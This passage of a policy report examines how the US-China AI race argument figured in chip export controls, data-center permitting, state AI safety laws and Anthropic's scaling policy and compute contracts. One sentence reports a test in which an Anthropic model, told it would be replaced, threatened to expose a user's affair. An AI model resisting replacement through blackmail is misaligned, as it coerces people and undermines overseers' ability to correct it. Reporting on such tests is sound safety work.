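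Trump then allowed sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for such chips and began judging each application separately. Sellers had to show that the exports would not reduce the supply for American customers, that the Chinese buyers screened their own users, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips.

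The department approved more than 879,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) takes these figures from records released by a House committee. Some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on a U.S. government list of Chinese military companies. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

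Deliveries lagged behind approvals, mainly because Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first chips arrived only in August 2026. By November several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission. In H100-equivalents, the chips in Hong Kong amounted to about two thirds of Huawei's expected 2026 output. On November 17 Nvidia announced, without explanation, that it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, where sales of that chip family were $2.4 billion in the latest quarter.

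The administration tightened the rules the same week. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced American chips located in other countries. Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million points on the government's scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 points each. That is a small fraction of the computing at a frontier training site.

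The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies. Amodei and Pottinger had called for limits like these in January 2025, so Anthropic got much of what it wanted nearly two years later. But the rule governs chips sent abroad, so it does not seem to prevent a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia.

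### Whether building did better than safety

| Request | What the government did | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster environmental review | Ordered agencies to share and write NEPA exclusions | Much of it depended on slow rule changes open to lawsuits |
| Federal land | Ordered agencies to offer sites | Four Energy Department sites named in 2025, without Biden's safety conditions |
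| Power lines | Made large lines for data centers eligible for faster permits | The order left state approval in place |
| Grid connections | FERC told grid operators to justify or change their rules | New proposals filed on November 16, 2026 |
| Government testing | Kept the testing office under a new name | Companies took part voluntarily |
| Public safety reporting | Left it out of the Action Plan | The September 2026 accord was voluntary |
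| No H20 sales to China | Blocked them in April 2025, allowed them in July | Overtaken by approval of the stronger H200 |
| Tighter chip controls | Loosened them in January 2026, tightened them in November | Remote-access rule in force, H200 shipments stopped |

The government acted on all four of Anthropic's building requests, mostly within days of the company's July report, and set deadlines for its agencies. It continued to test models but did not require developers to take part. On chips, it twice did the opposite of what Anthropic wanted before partly adopting the company's position.

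The difference is smaller when measured by finished work instead of official support. The environmental order gave agencies a long list of tasks, and the grid operators were still proposing rules sixteen months after the Action Plan. The remote-access rule, by contrast, took effect within days. Anthropic's more drastic ideas, such as forcing utilities to connect AI sites under defense or emergency powers, appear in neither Trump's order nor FERC's.

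Part of the difference also has a fairly innocent explanation. Trump had campaigned on faster construction and less regulation, which many companies also wanted. Rules on testing and transparency would have added regulation, and chip controls would have cost Nvidia billions of dollars and annoyed Beijing during trade talks. The administration could have ended up favoring data centers without using the China argument cynically, simply by accepting it where it supported what the president already wanted and giving it less weight elsewhere.

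### How much Anthropic influenced

Anthropic's July report is very unlikely to have shaped a plan and an order that came out two days later, but the administration had received the company's March letter more than four months earlier. Biden's order, which made a similar security argument for leasing federal land to AI companies, came before both the letter and the report.

Anthropic's letter was also one of many. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, compared the main submissions the White House received in March 2025 and found concern about China in nearly all of them. OpenAI, Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, also pressed for more energy and infrastructure. OpenAI and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested special zones with partial exemptions from NEPA, four months before Anthropic proposed its own exemption.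 Anthropic's most distinctive request, a national target of 50 gigawatts, appears in neither the Action Plan nor Trump's order.

Government actions that matched Anthropic's requests are therefore weak evidence of its influence. Cases where the two disagreed are more informative, because Anthropic would have had to change officials' minds, and it failed to do so on the H20 and the H200. Anthropic may well have supplied useful detail about permits, and praise from a company known for worrying about AI may have helped the administration present its plan as responsible. But the government would probably have tried to speed up data centers without Anthropic.

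The new chip rule probably owes more to a scandal than to Anthropic. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) called the rule "long-awaited" and the latest sign of how the affair was influencing policy. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If so, officials for a while put a trade truce with China ahead of the AI race.

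### The same race, opposite policies

Other companies used the rivalry with China to argue for different policies. According to Just Security, OpenAI said in March 2025 that letting AI developers train on copyrighted work was a "matter of national security" because Chinese developers have "unfettered access" to it. News publishers replied that AI companies were using their work without permission and cutting into their revenue. OpenAI and Google both wanted federal law to override state AI rules because they thought those rules could undermine the American lead.

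Google, itself a cloud company, also wanted export controls that would not impose "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. It opposed forcing developers to disclose how their models are built, arguing that this could give malicious actors a "roadmap" around the safeguards. Anthropic faced the same competition from China but wanted stricter chip controls and more disclosure about safety. The two positions on disclosure may be closer than they sound, because developers could be required to publish test results without revealing a model's design.

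Groups that did not sell AI models also disagreed. Anthropic wanted labs to guard their model weights so that China could not steal them. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that restricting open models, whose weights anyone can download, would cede leadership in them to foreign adversaries. A policymaker who accepted that America must beat China would still not know whether to keep a given model's weights secret or publish them.

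OpenAI went further than Anthropic on electricity. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, it called for the United States to build 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity every year. It called the difference between China's new capacity in 2024 and America's an "electron gap." OpenAI's figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 50 gigawatts, which was the total power AI would need in 2028, because it was a yearly addition to the whole country's supply. The target would have nearly doubled America's building rate, but was still less than a quarter of China's. The comparison with China made the target sound urgent but didn't explain its size, since matching China would have required far more and merely staying ahead in AI might have required less.

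The sharpest conflict was between Anthropic and Nvidia. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country," as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He thinks America leads when the world's developers build on American chips and software, and that a ban gives Huawei a protected market in which to improve. Anthropic thinks America leads by having far more computing power than China, so every advanced chip sold there reduces the lead. Each view fits the company's business, since Nvidia earns money from the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that would use the chips.

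They disagree partly about whether American sales would make China less determined to build its own chips. Anthropic predicted in July 2025 that they would not, and Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s, even while Chinese companies were short of computing power, supports that prediction. Huang's defenders can answer that Beijing became so determined only after Washington began restricting chips in 2022, and that by 2026 Chinese manufacturers had already taken much of the market. Both could be right if the controls pushed China toward self-reliance and were lifted too late to reverse it. In that case, selling China more chips now would give it computing power without gaining the United States much lasting influence.

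## June 2025 to spring 2026: the China argument in disputes over AI safety law

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Congress had no broad AI safety law, so the ban would have stopped state legislators, the only American lawmakers close to passing one. Many supporters said the country needed the ban to beat China.

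### The ten-year ban on state laws

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, led the push in the Senate. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that any Republican who voted to remove the ban would give "a massive gift to communist China." House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that fifty states "hyper-regulating" AI would have national security implications.

Businesses that supported the ban talked less about China. The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a press release, promoted the ban as a way to beat China and quoted eleven supporters, mostly trade associations and conservative groups. Only one, a startup association, named China. Five others appealed to American leadership or competitiveness, and the most common complaint was that small companies would struggle to comply with differing state laws.

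Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times in early June. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him calling it "far too blunt an instrument," because AI might change the world within two years and Congress had no plan to replace the state laws. He described a test in which Anthropic's newest model, told that it would soon be replaced, threatened to expose a user's affair. He wanted a federal law requiring developers to publish how they test their models and how they handle the risks. Once passed, it could override similar state laws.

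But he also called the motives for the ban "understandable," including the fear that state laws would make it harder to compete with China. He praised Trump for restricting chip exports and for making AI infrastructure easier to build, and wrote that the government should be able to both "beat China" and make AI safe. He was trying to persuade Republicans that transparency was compatible with winning the race, and did not question the race.

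On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that a majority of Republican governors had opposed the ban, as had parents who blamed online services for their children's deaths. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect state laws on child safety and on the use of musicians' voices. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skremetti, acknowledged the risk of competition from China, which Cruz had used to argue for the ban, but still objected that the ban was too broad.

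The ban had more support than the vote suggests. Over the previous weekend Cruz and Blackburn had negotiated a five-year version with exemptions for some of the laws she cared about, and Cruz thought it would have passed easily. When Blackburn backed out, he gave up and voted to remove his own provision. Jim Steyer, whose children's advocacy group opposed the ban, said that hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. The China argument failed to save the ban, but the ban might have survived if Blackburn had kept to the deal.

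### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most capable models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people would use them. That objection had little to do with China. He then asked a group of experts for recommendations, which legislators drew on for a narrower bill, SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

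SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8. It would have preferred a federal law but wrote that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington." Opponents mostly relied on arguments unrelated to China. Two executives at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that many state AI bills might violate the Constitution by interfering with trade between states, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of the month.

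The state where most of the leading American labs are based passed a safety law while politicians in Washington were constantly talking about a race. But the law required fairly little of those labs. Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. A company can be fined for breaking its published plan, but it decides most of what the plan contains.

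SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, and the China argument probably explains only a small part of the difference. Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047 and explained why in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a 2026 essay on his website. He wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly how the dangers would appear, so a detailed law might have created a lot of pointless work and missed the worst risks. He argued that publishing test results would produce the evidence for a better law later.

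Amodei's public requests had also become milder. In 2023 he had accepted that strict tests might have to slow AI development. Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* reported that in September 2025 he wanted "a very loose set of requirements" that would not slow innovation. He asked for export controls on chips at the same event. The milder requests may have been a realistic response to a government that disliked regulation, but they meant that even the industry's best-known supporter of AI safety laws was asking for very little regulation.

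New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said the bill would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. Anthropic did not endorse that version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban on releasing such models, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and brought most of the text close to SB 53.

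In this case, someone used the race with China to argue against the RAISE Act, and the law was weakened. But Hochul publicly justified the changes by saying that New York and California should have a common standard. That addresses the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, which people could make even if China had no AI industry. Amodei later listed RAISE among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass, along with SB 53 and a 2026 transparency law in Illinois.

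### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which a company gets the government to write rules that favor it over its competitors. He blamed Anthropic for a wave of state AI bills that he said were harming startups. He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about being afraid of what AI might become.

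The charge fits SB 53 poorly, because the law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Startups too small to afford a compliance department are exempt from those duties. Anthropic might still gain something, since a law based on its existing practices would cost it less than it would cost large competitors that do less. But that is true of any company that behaves better than the law requires and then asks for a stricter law.

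Amodei replied a week later with a statement on American leadership in AI. Sacks had accused him of hurting startups, and Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempted smaller companies. He also emphasized how much Anthropic agreed with the administration, citing the company's support for the Action Plan. He presented himself as tougher on China, arguing that filling Chinese data centers with American chips endangered America's lead more than a state transparency law did.

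Sacks used China against regulation more directly in August 2026, in another argument with Amodei. He wrote that a federal AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China," which would not accept the same limits. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he also predicted long queues for model approval. By then Amodei had proposed that independent experts test the most capable models and that the government be able to block unsafe ones, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe airplanes.

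### The executive order and the election money

By September 2025, Cruz had revived the idea of blocking state AI laws, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Republican leaders in the House tried that autumn to add it to the annual defense bill. When that failed too, Trump acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department on December 11 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. One reason he gave was that the United States was in a race with its adversaries for supremacy in AI.

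The president's order is the best evidence from the period that framing AI as a race with China weakens safety scrutiny. In it, he cited the race as a reason to attack state AI laws and told federal agencies to act on it. In Floyd's terms, somebody with power behaved differently. But the order did not repeal any state law, because only Congress or a court can override one. Hochul signed RAISE the following week, and Illinois passed its own law in 2026. The order may have deterred other states from passing bills, but that would be hard to detect.

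Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety and most of those on data center infrastructure. If Congress passed it, a state might lose the power to make an AI developer publish its safety tests but keep most of its power over where the developer builds. The argument that America is in a race with China did not lead even to a proposal for a general exemption of data centers from state rules.

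Both sides had also begun to spend heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025. It promised to oppose policies that would let China overtake the United States in AI. The first candidate it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored RAISE and was running for Congress.

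In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The group opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something stronger, and wants tighter controls on chip exports. Concern about China could have led a donor to support either group.

Some of the ads against Bores attacked his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than his position on AI. The ads' funders apparently thought immigration would sway Democratic voters in Manhattan more than the race with China would. The China argument may be more useful for persuading donors and officials than for winning elections.

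### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic could also restrain itself without a law. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which set out how dangerous a model could become before the company needed stronger safeguards. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that the company's commitments had "held up pretty well," unlike those of some competitors.

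On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version without a general promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, explains that the old promise had never been absolute. The 2023 version allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency," for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of danger without equivalent protection.

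The old policy started with strict safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if competitors were careless. Under the new one, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and adopts stricter ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. It kept all its existing protections, including those against people using Claude to make biological weapons. The stricter measures for future models became recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic will follow them alone only in certain cases.

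Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two cases in which the company would still delay a highly capable model. In the first, all the competitors with such models can make a strong argument that they have contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. In the second, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then delay its own for as long as necessary to make it safe, but only while it believed it had a significant lead.

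The second case turns Amodei's argument about using a lead for safety into company policy. But the rule requires Anthropic to lead every competitor, including OpenAI and Google, so more American data centers could widen the country's lead over China for years without giving Anthropic a reason to use it.

One of the changes is awkward for Anthropic's China argument. The old policy would eventually have required security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its models. The new one recommends that level of security to the industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to wait until it can meet it. A year earlier, the company had warned the White House that such a theft could undermine export controls. It still plans ambitious research on security, and it may be right that no company can stop the best state hackers alone.

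### Why Anthropic changed the policy

In the policy's introduction, Anthropic gave competition as the main reason. If one developer paused and the others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful developer would lose its chance to do useful safety research. It added that this had not happened yet. Anthropic did not mention China in that explanation, which applies equally to American competitors.

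Anthropic (2026) gave a wider set of reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model was dangerous. It had applied stricter protections to some models in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that they would help someone make a biological weapon, but later research had not shown that they would. The strictest safeguards in the old policy might also be impossible without government help, which Anthropic said an "anti-regulatory political climate" made unlikely. It wrote that policymakers had turned toward "AI competitiveness and economic growth" and that safety had made little progress in Washington.

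Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave a somewhat different account in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that the change was mainly meant to fix a badly designed policy, and that the lack of regulation was not new. If Anthropic had decided that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop development for years. That prospect put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that models were less dangerous, or safeguards better, than they really were. He did not think the staff had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself.

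Karnofsky also doubted that a pause by Anthropic would persuade anyone else to stop. Some companies close behind would treat it "as an opportunity rather than a warning," he wrote, and without strong evidence of danger the public might conclude that Anthropic was raising a false alarm. He thought Anthropic could reduce risk more by setting ambitious goals it could reach. Anthropic now publishes a list of these goals, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. In some circumstances outside experts must review the report.

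His argument is strongest as a criticism of the old promise. If the people bound by a promise don't believe in it, they will probably find a way around it when it becomes hard to keep, and it is better to know that in advance. Williams and Freund were unhappy about the revision at first but came to a similar view. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the reports, and that Anthropic would mostly be judging its own performance.

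Other critics were angrier in the discussion of Karnofsky's post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One commenter said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had chosen careers because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of this, though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the promise was binding. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers now expected the company to make some effort on safety but to do nothing that would seriously interfere with its business.

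The revision also affects what lawmakers can do. Karnofsky observed that lawmakers find it much easier to require what developers already do, and SB 53 and RAISE both grew partly out of policies like Anthropic's. If the leading companies stop promising to pause, a law requiring them to pause becomes harder to pass. Karnofsky agreed that society "can't leave this up to the companies." Williams and Freund concluded that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic did so later in 2026, when it proposed mandatory testing.

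Soon afterward, China became part of Amodei's public reasoning about a pause. In June 2026 he told Good Morning America (2026) that the world should at least try to agree on one, but that every relevant developer would have to take part, "including geopolitical adversaries," and others would have to be able to verify it. He added that he did not trust China. These conditions are reasonable for a worldwide pause, but they also make it very unlikely that Anthropic will have to stop.

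### What the surveys can show

No published experiment seems to have measured whether the China argument weakens support for AI safety laws or changes support for data centers. Researchers could test this with a survey that randomly divides people into two groups, tells only one about the race with China, and asks both the same question about regulation or a new data center. Any difference larger than chance would come from the message.

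The closest evidence is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. They surveyed about 2,000 American adults in 2018. Some read that the United States had to invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and others read warnings that an AI arms race could lead to war. Respondents mildly favored both more military AI and more cooperation with China, and many saw no conflict between the two. Those who read about the danger of war agreed more with cooperating than with military spending. But the survey measured opinions about arms and diplomacy at a time when hardly anyone had used a chatbot like Claude, so it is weak evidence of whether presenting AI as a race with China would turn people against a law like SB 53.

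A newer poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, did find a change in opinion. The group asked Americans which AI policies they preferred, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent. This suggests that the argument can change people's minds, but the poll had no comparison group, and people who are asked the same question again after an alarming prompt can guess what interests the pollster. Even after the prompt, two thirds of respondents did not choose the fastest development.

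When polls ask people to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China, most respondents tend to choose safety. In April 2026 most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans supported regulation less than Democrats and independents did. The firm works mostly for Democrats and progressive groups, and "stricter rules" are easy to support when the question doesn't name any.

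*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists' groups that wants stronger copyright protection. The poll compared support for each idea but didn't measure what people would give up to get it. Together, the polls make it unlikely that politicians oppose safety rules because voters demand a race with China.

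### Whether Anthropic arms its opponents

Some critics think Anthropic makes safety laws harder to pass even when it supports them, because it keeps repeating the premise that the laws' opponents rely on. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion made a version of this charge, writing that Anthropic treats the lack of political will for a pause as an unfortunate fact about the world, even though Amodei's own essays had helped make a pause seem unthinkable.

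This point has some merit. In February 2025 Amodei conceded the China argument to opponents of safety bills, and four months later he asked senators to reject a ban on state AI laws whose supporters were making nearly the same argument. His answer was to put export controls first and then safety rules, but the government was free to do neither. It later loosened the chip controls and tried to block the state laws.

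The opponents could make the China argument without Anthropic, though. Before 2025, when Cruz was still the Senate Commerce Committee's senior minority member, he warned in the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* that AI regulation would put the United States behind China. Opponents of privacy and antitrust laws had used the same argument by 2022. In his 2025 interview about the ban, Cruz justified light regulation with the history of the internet in the 1990s and did not cite Anthropic. Sacks made the China argument while attacking Anthropic.

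Talking about China may also have helped Anthropic persuade Republicans to listen. A Republican senator who would ignore a warning about runaway AI might pay attention to a company that wanted tougher chip controls, though it is hard to say how often this worked. The Republicans who did most to defeat the ban talked about children, musicians and states' rights, and the federal transparency law that Amodei said would help beat China did not pass.

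The critics' charge is probably true in a weaker form. Anthropic made its opponents' China argument harder to answer, though it did not give them that argument. A senator who wanted to say that the country had time for a few months of safety testing would have found little help in *Build AI in America*, where Anthropic warned that the United States could lose its lead through delays. Anthropic could have asked for the power plants and also told officials how large that lead was and how much time it left for testing.

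## October 2025 to November 2026: Anthropic's data-center contracts and the reasons given for them

In July 2025 Anthropic told the government that the United States needed at least 50 gigawatts of AI capacity to keep its lead. By October 2026 Anthropic had signed contracts for about 15 gigawatts for its own use, which it had to explain to customers, suppliers and, once it decided to go public, investors. If staying ahead of China was the reason for building on this scale, one would expect Anthropic to give them that reason too.

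### The first three announcements

In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to one million of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. The deal was worth tens of billions of dollars and would supply well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. In *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services*, the company said it had more than 300,000 business customers and that the number of large accounts had grown almost sevenfold in a year. It said the chips would let it serve those customers, keep its models at the frontier, and do more safety testing and research. Anthropic did not mention China, national security or American leadership in the announcement.

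Anthropic (2025) did give a national reason on November 12, when it announced that it would invest $50 billion in data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a company that builds them for AI developers. It said the project would help meet the goals of President Trump's AI Action Plan, maintain American leadership in AI, and create about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs. But to explain the size of the investment, Anthropic again cited customer demand, saying the scale was "necessary to meet the growing demand for Claude" while keeping its research at the frontier.

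Six days later, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and to contract for up to a gigawatt more (Anthropic, 2025). Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic in return. The stated benefits were wider access to Claude and more choice of models for Azure's business customers.

Anthropic had described the same kind of infrastructure differently to the government. In its July report, Anthropic called it the energy and computing "needed for AI leadership several years from now" and disputed the view that the United States could not build it in time. The two explanations can both be true, but Anthropic, not the government, had come up with the figure of 50 gigawatts for how much was needed.

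### From one gigawatt to fifteen

The contracts became much larger in 2026. *Meet the father of Claude*, inter.capital's profile for investors, puts three agreements from that spring at about $145 billion in total. They were with Amazon, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and with SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, which also develops AI models. The SpaceX agreement was initially worth up to $45 billion, but further deals had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion by October, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

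Some suppliers also became investors. According to *Anthropic OpenAI fight for compute*, the chipmaker AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic when Anthropic agreed to buy its chips. Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out* says a deal with the cloud company Nscale suggests that Anthropic worries more about running short of computing power than of customers.

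Much of this building takes place under other companies' names. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of about $36 billion in which a separate company buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The chips are for sites reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces other contracts through the suppliers' financial filings.

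| Date | Partner | Money | Power | Location | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Google | Tens of billions | Over 1 GW in 2026 | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Nov 2025 | Fluidstack | $50 billion | Not stated | Texas, New York | Anthropic |
| Nov 2025 | Microsoft, Nvidia | $30 billion | Up to 1 GW | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Apr 2026 | Amazon | Over $100 billion in ten years | Up to 5 GW | Not stated | Augment |
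| Apr 2026 | Google, Broadcom | Not stated | About 3.5 GW, 2027 to 2031 | Not stated | inter.capital |
| May to Oct 2026 | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | Not stated | Colossus sites, around Memphis | Forlini |
| 2026 | AMD | Not stated | Up to 2 GW from 2027 | Undecided | *Anthropic OpenAI fight for compute* |
| 2026 | Nscale | About $45 billion in six years | 460 MW | West Virginia | Vested Finance |
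| 2026 | TeraWulf | Not stated | 401 MW | Kentucky | Cape Fear Advisors |

Adding up the rows could count the same capacity twice, because a chip supplier and the owner of a building may each announce it. Lockwood, for example, notes that the Fluidstack data centers could overlap with sites belonging to TeraWulf and another company, Cipher.

*How AI is powered* (2026), the Better Data Center Project's study of Anthropic's electricity use, gives a better total of 15 gigawatts under contract by October 2026, of which 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts belonged to identifiable sites. The group is critical of the industry's reliance on gas. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives a timetable: 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028.

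Anthropic's 2025 forecast implied about 10 gigawatts for each leading company in 2028. Anthropic has now contracted for about 15 gigawatts. If all of it were in the United States, that would be 30 percent of the 50 gigawatts that Anthropic had said the whole American AI sector required.

Anthropic's sales growth is the most likely cause of the increase. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Nothing China did in that year would explain why Anthropic needed 15 gigawatts instead of 10.

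Those sales also help pay to keep an American lab at the frontier, which is a good reason to let Anthropic build. It is a weaker reason for government help, since a company whose revenue grows twelvefold in a year already has plenty of incentive to build.

### What a month is worth

Anthropic would gain a great deal from faster approvals. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* reports that the company was pushing its partners to speed up $530 billion of leased data centers, because each server switched on sooner might be "wildly profitable." Parekh, discussing that report, puts the gain at $1.3 billion for every month saved. At that rate, getting a permit or grid connection a year early would be worth almost $16 billion.

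Delay is also expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than similar computing under its long contracts. That spending and a $2.0 billion accounting charge for matching employees' donations turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third.

By comparison, Anthropic spent only about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, which shows how little a company has to spend to ask for something worth billions. Companies have to disclose the subjects their lobbyists raise with officials, but not how much they spend on each subject or what the lobbyists argue. The total can't show whether Anthropic put more effort into permits than into chip controls or safety rules. Any company in Anthropic's position would want faster permits, whatever it thought about China,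 so the request by itself is not evidence that Anthropic's fear of China is sincere or insincere.

### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that American companies must file before selling shares to the public. It is a useful comparison with a policy paper because investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, with no reference to the United States or to democracies.

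Anthropic explains its need for computing in commercial terms. Forlini reports that the company told investors its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" and that it competes for this with some of the world's richest technology companies. It buys most of its computing from three American companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have also invested in it, buy its products and sell AI of their own. It warned that they might "prioritize their own compute needs."

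*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows AI safety, interprets the company's main business plan as recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. He also found that Anthropic played down the danger from AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, and tried to sound like a normal company.

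An amended prospectus on November 2 put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That is around thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, though some contracts last two decades. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, counts $213.8 billion of commitments that can be terminated or that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for the first of them, and the data centers meant to replace that capacity may not be ready by then.

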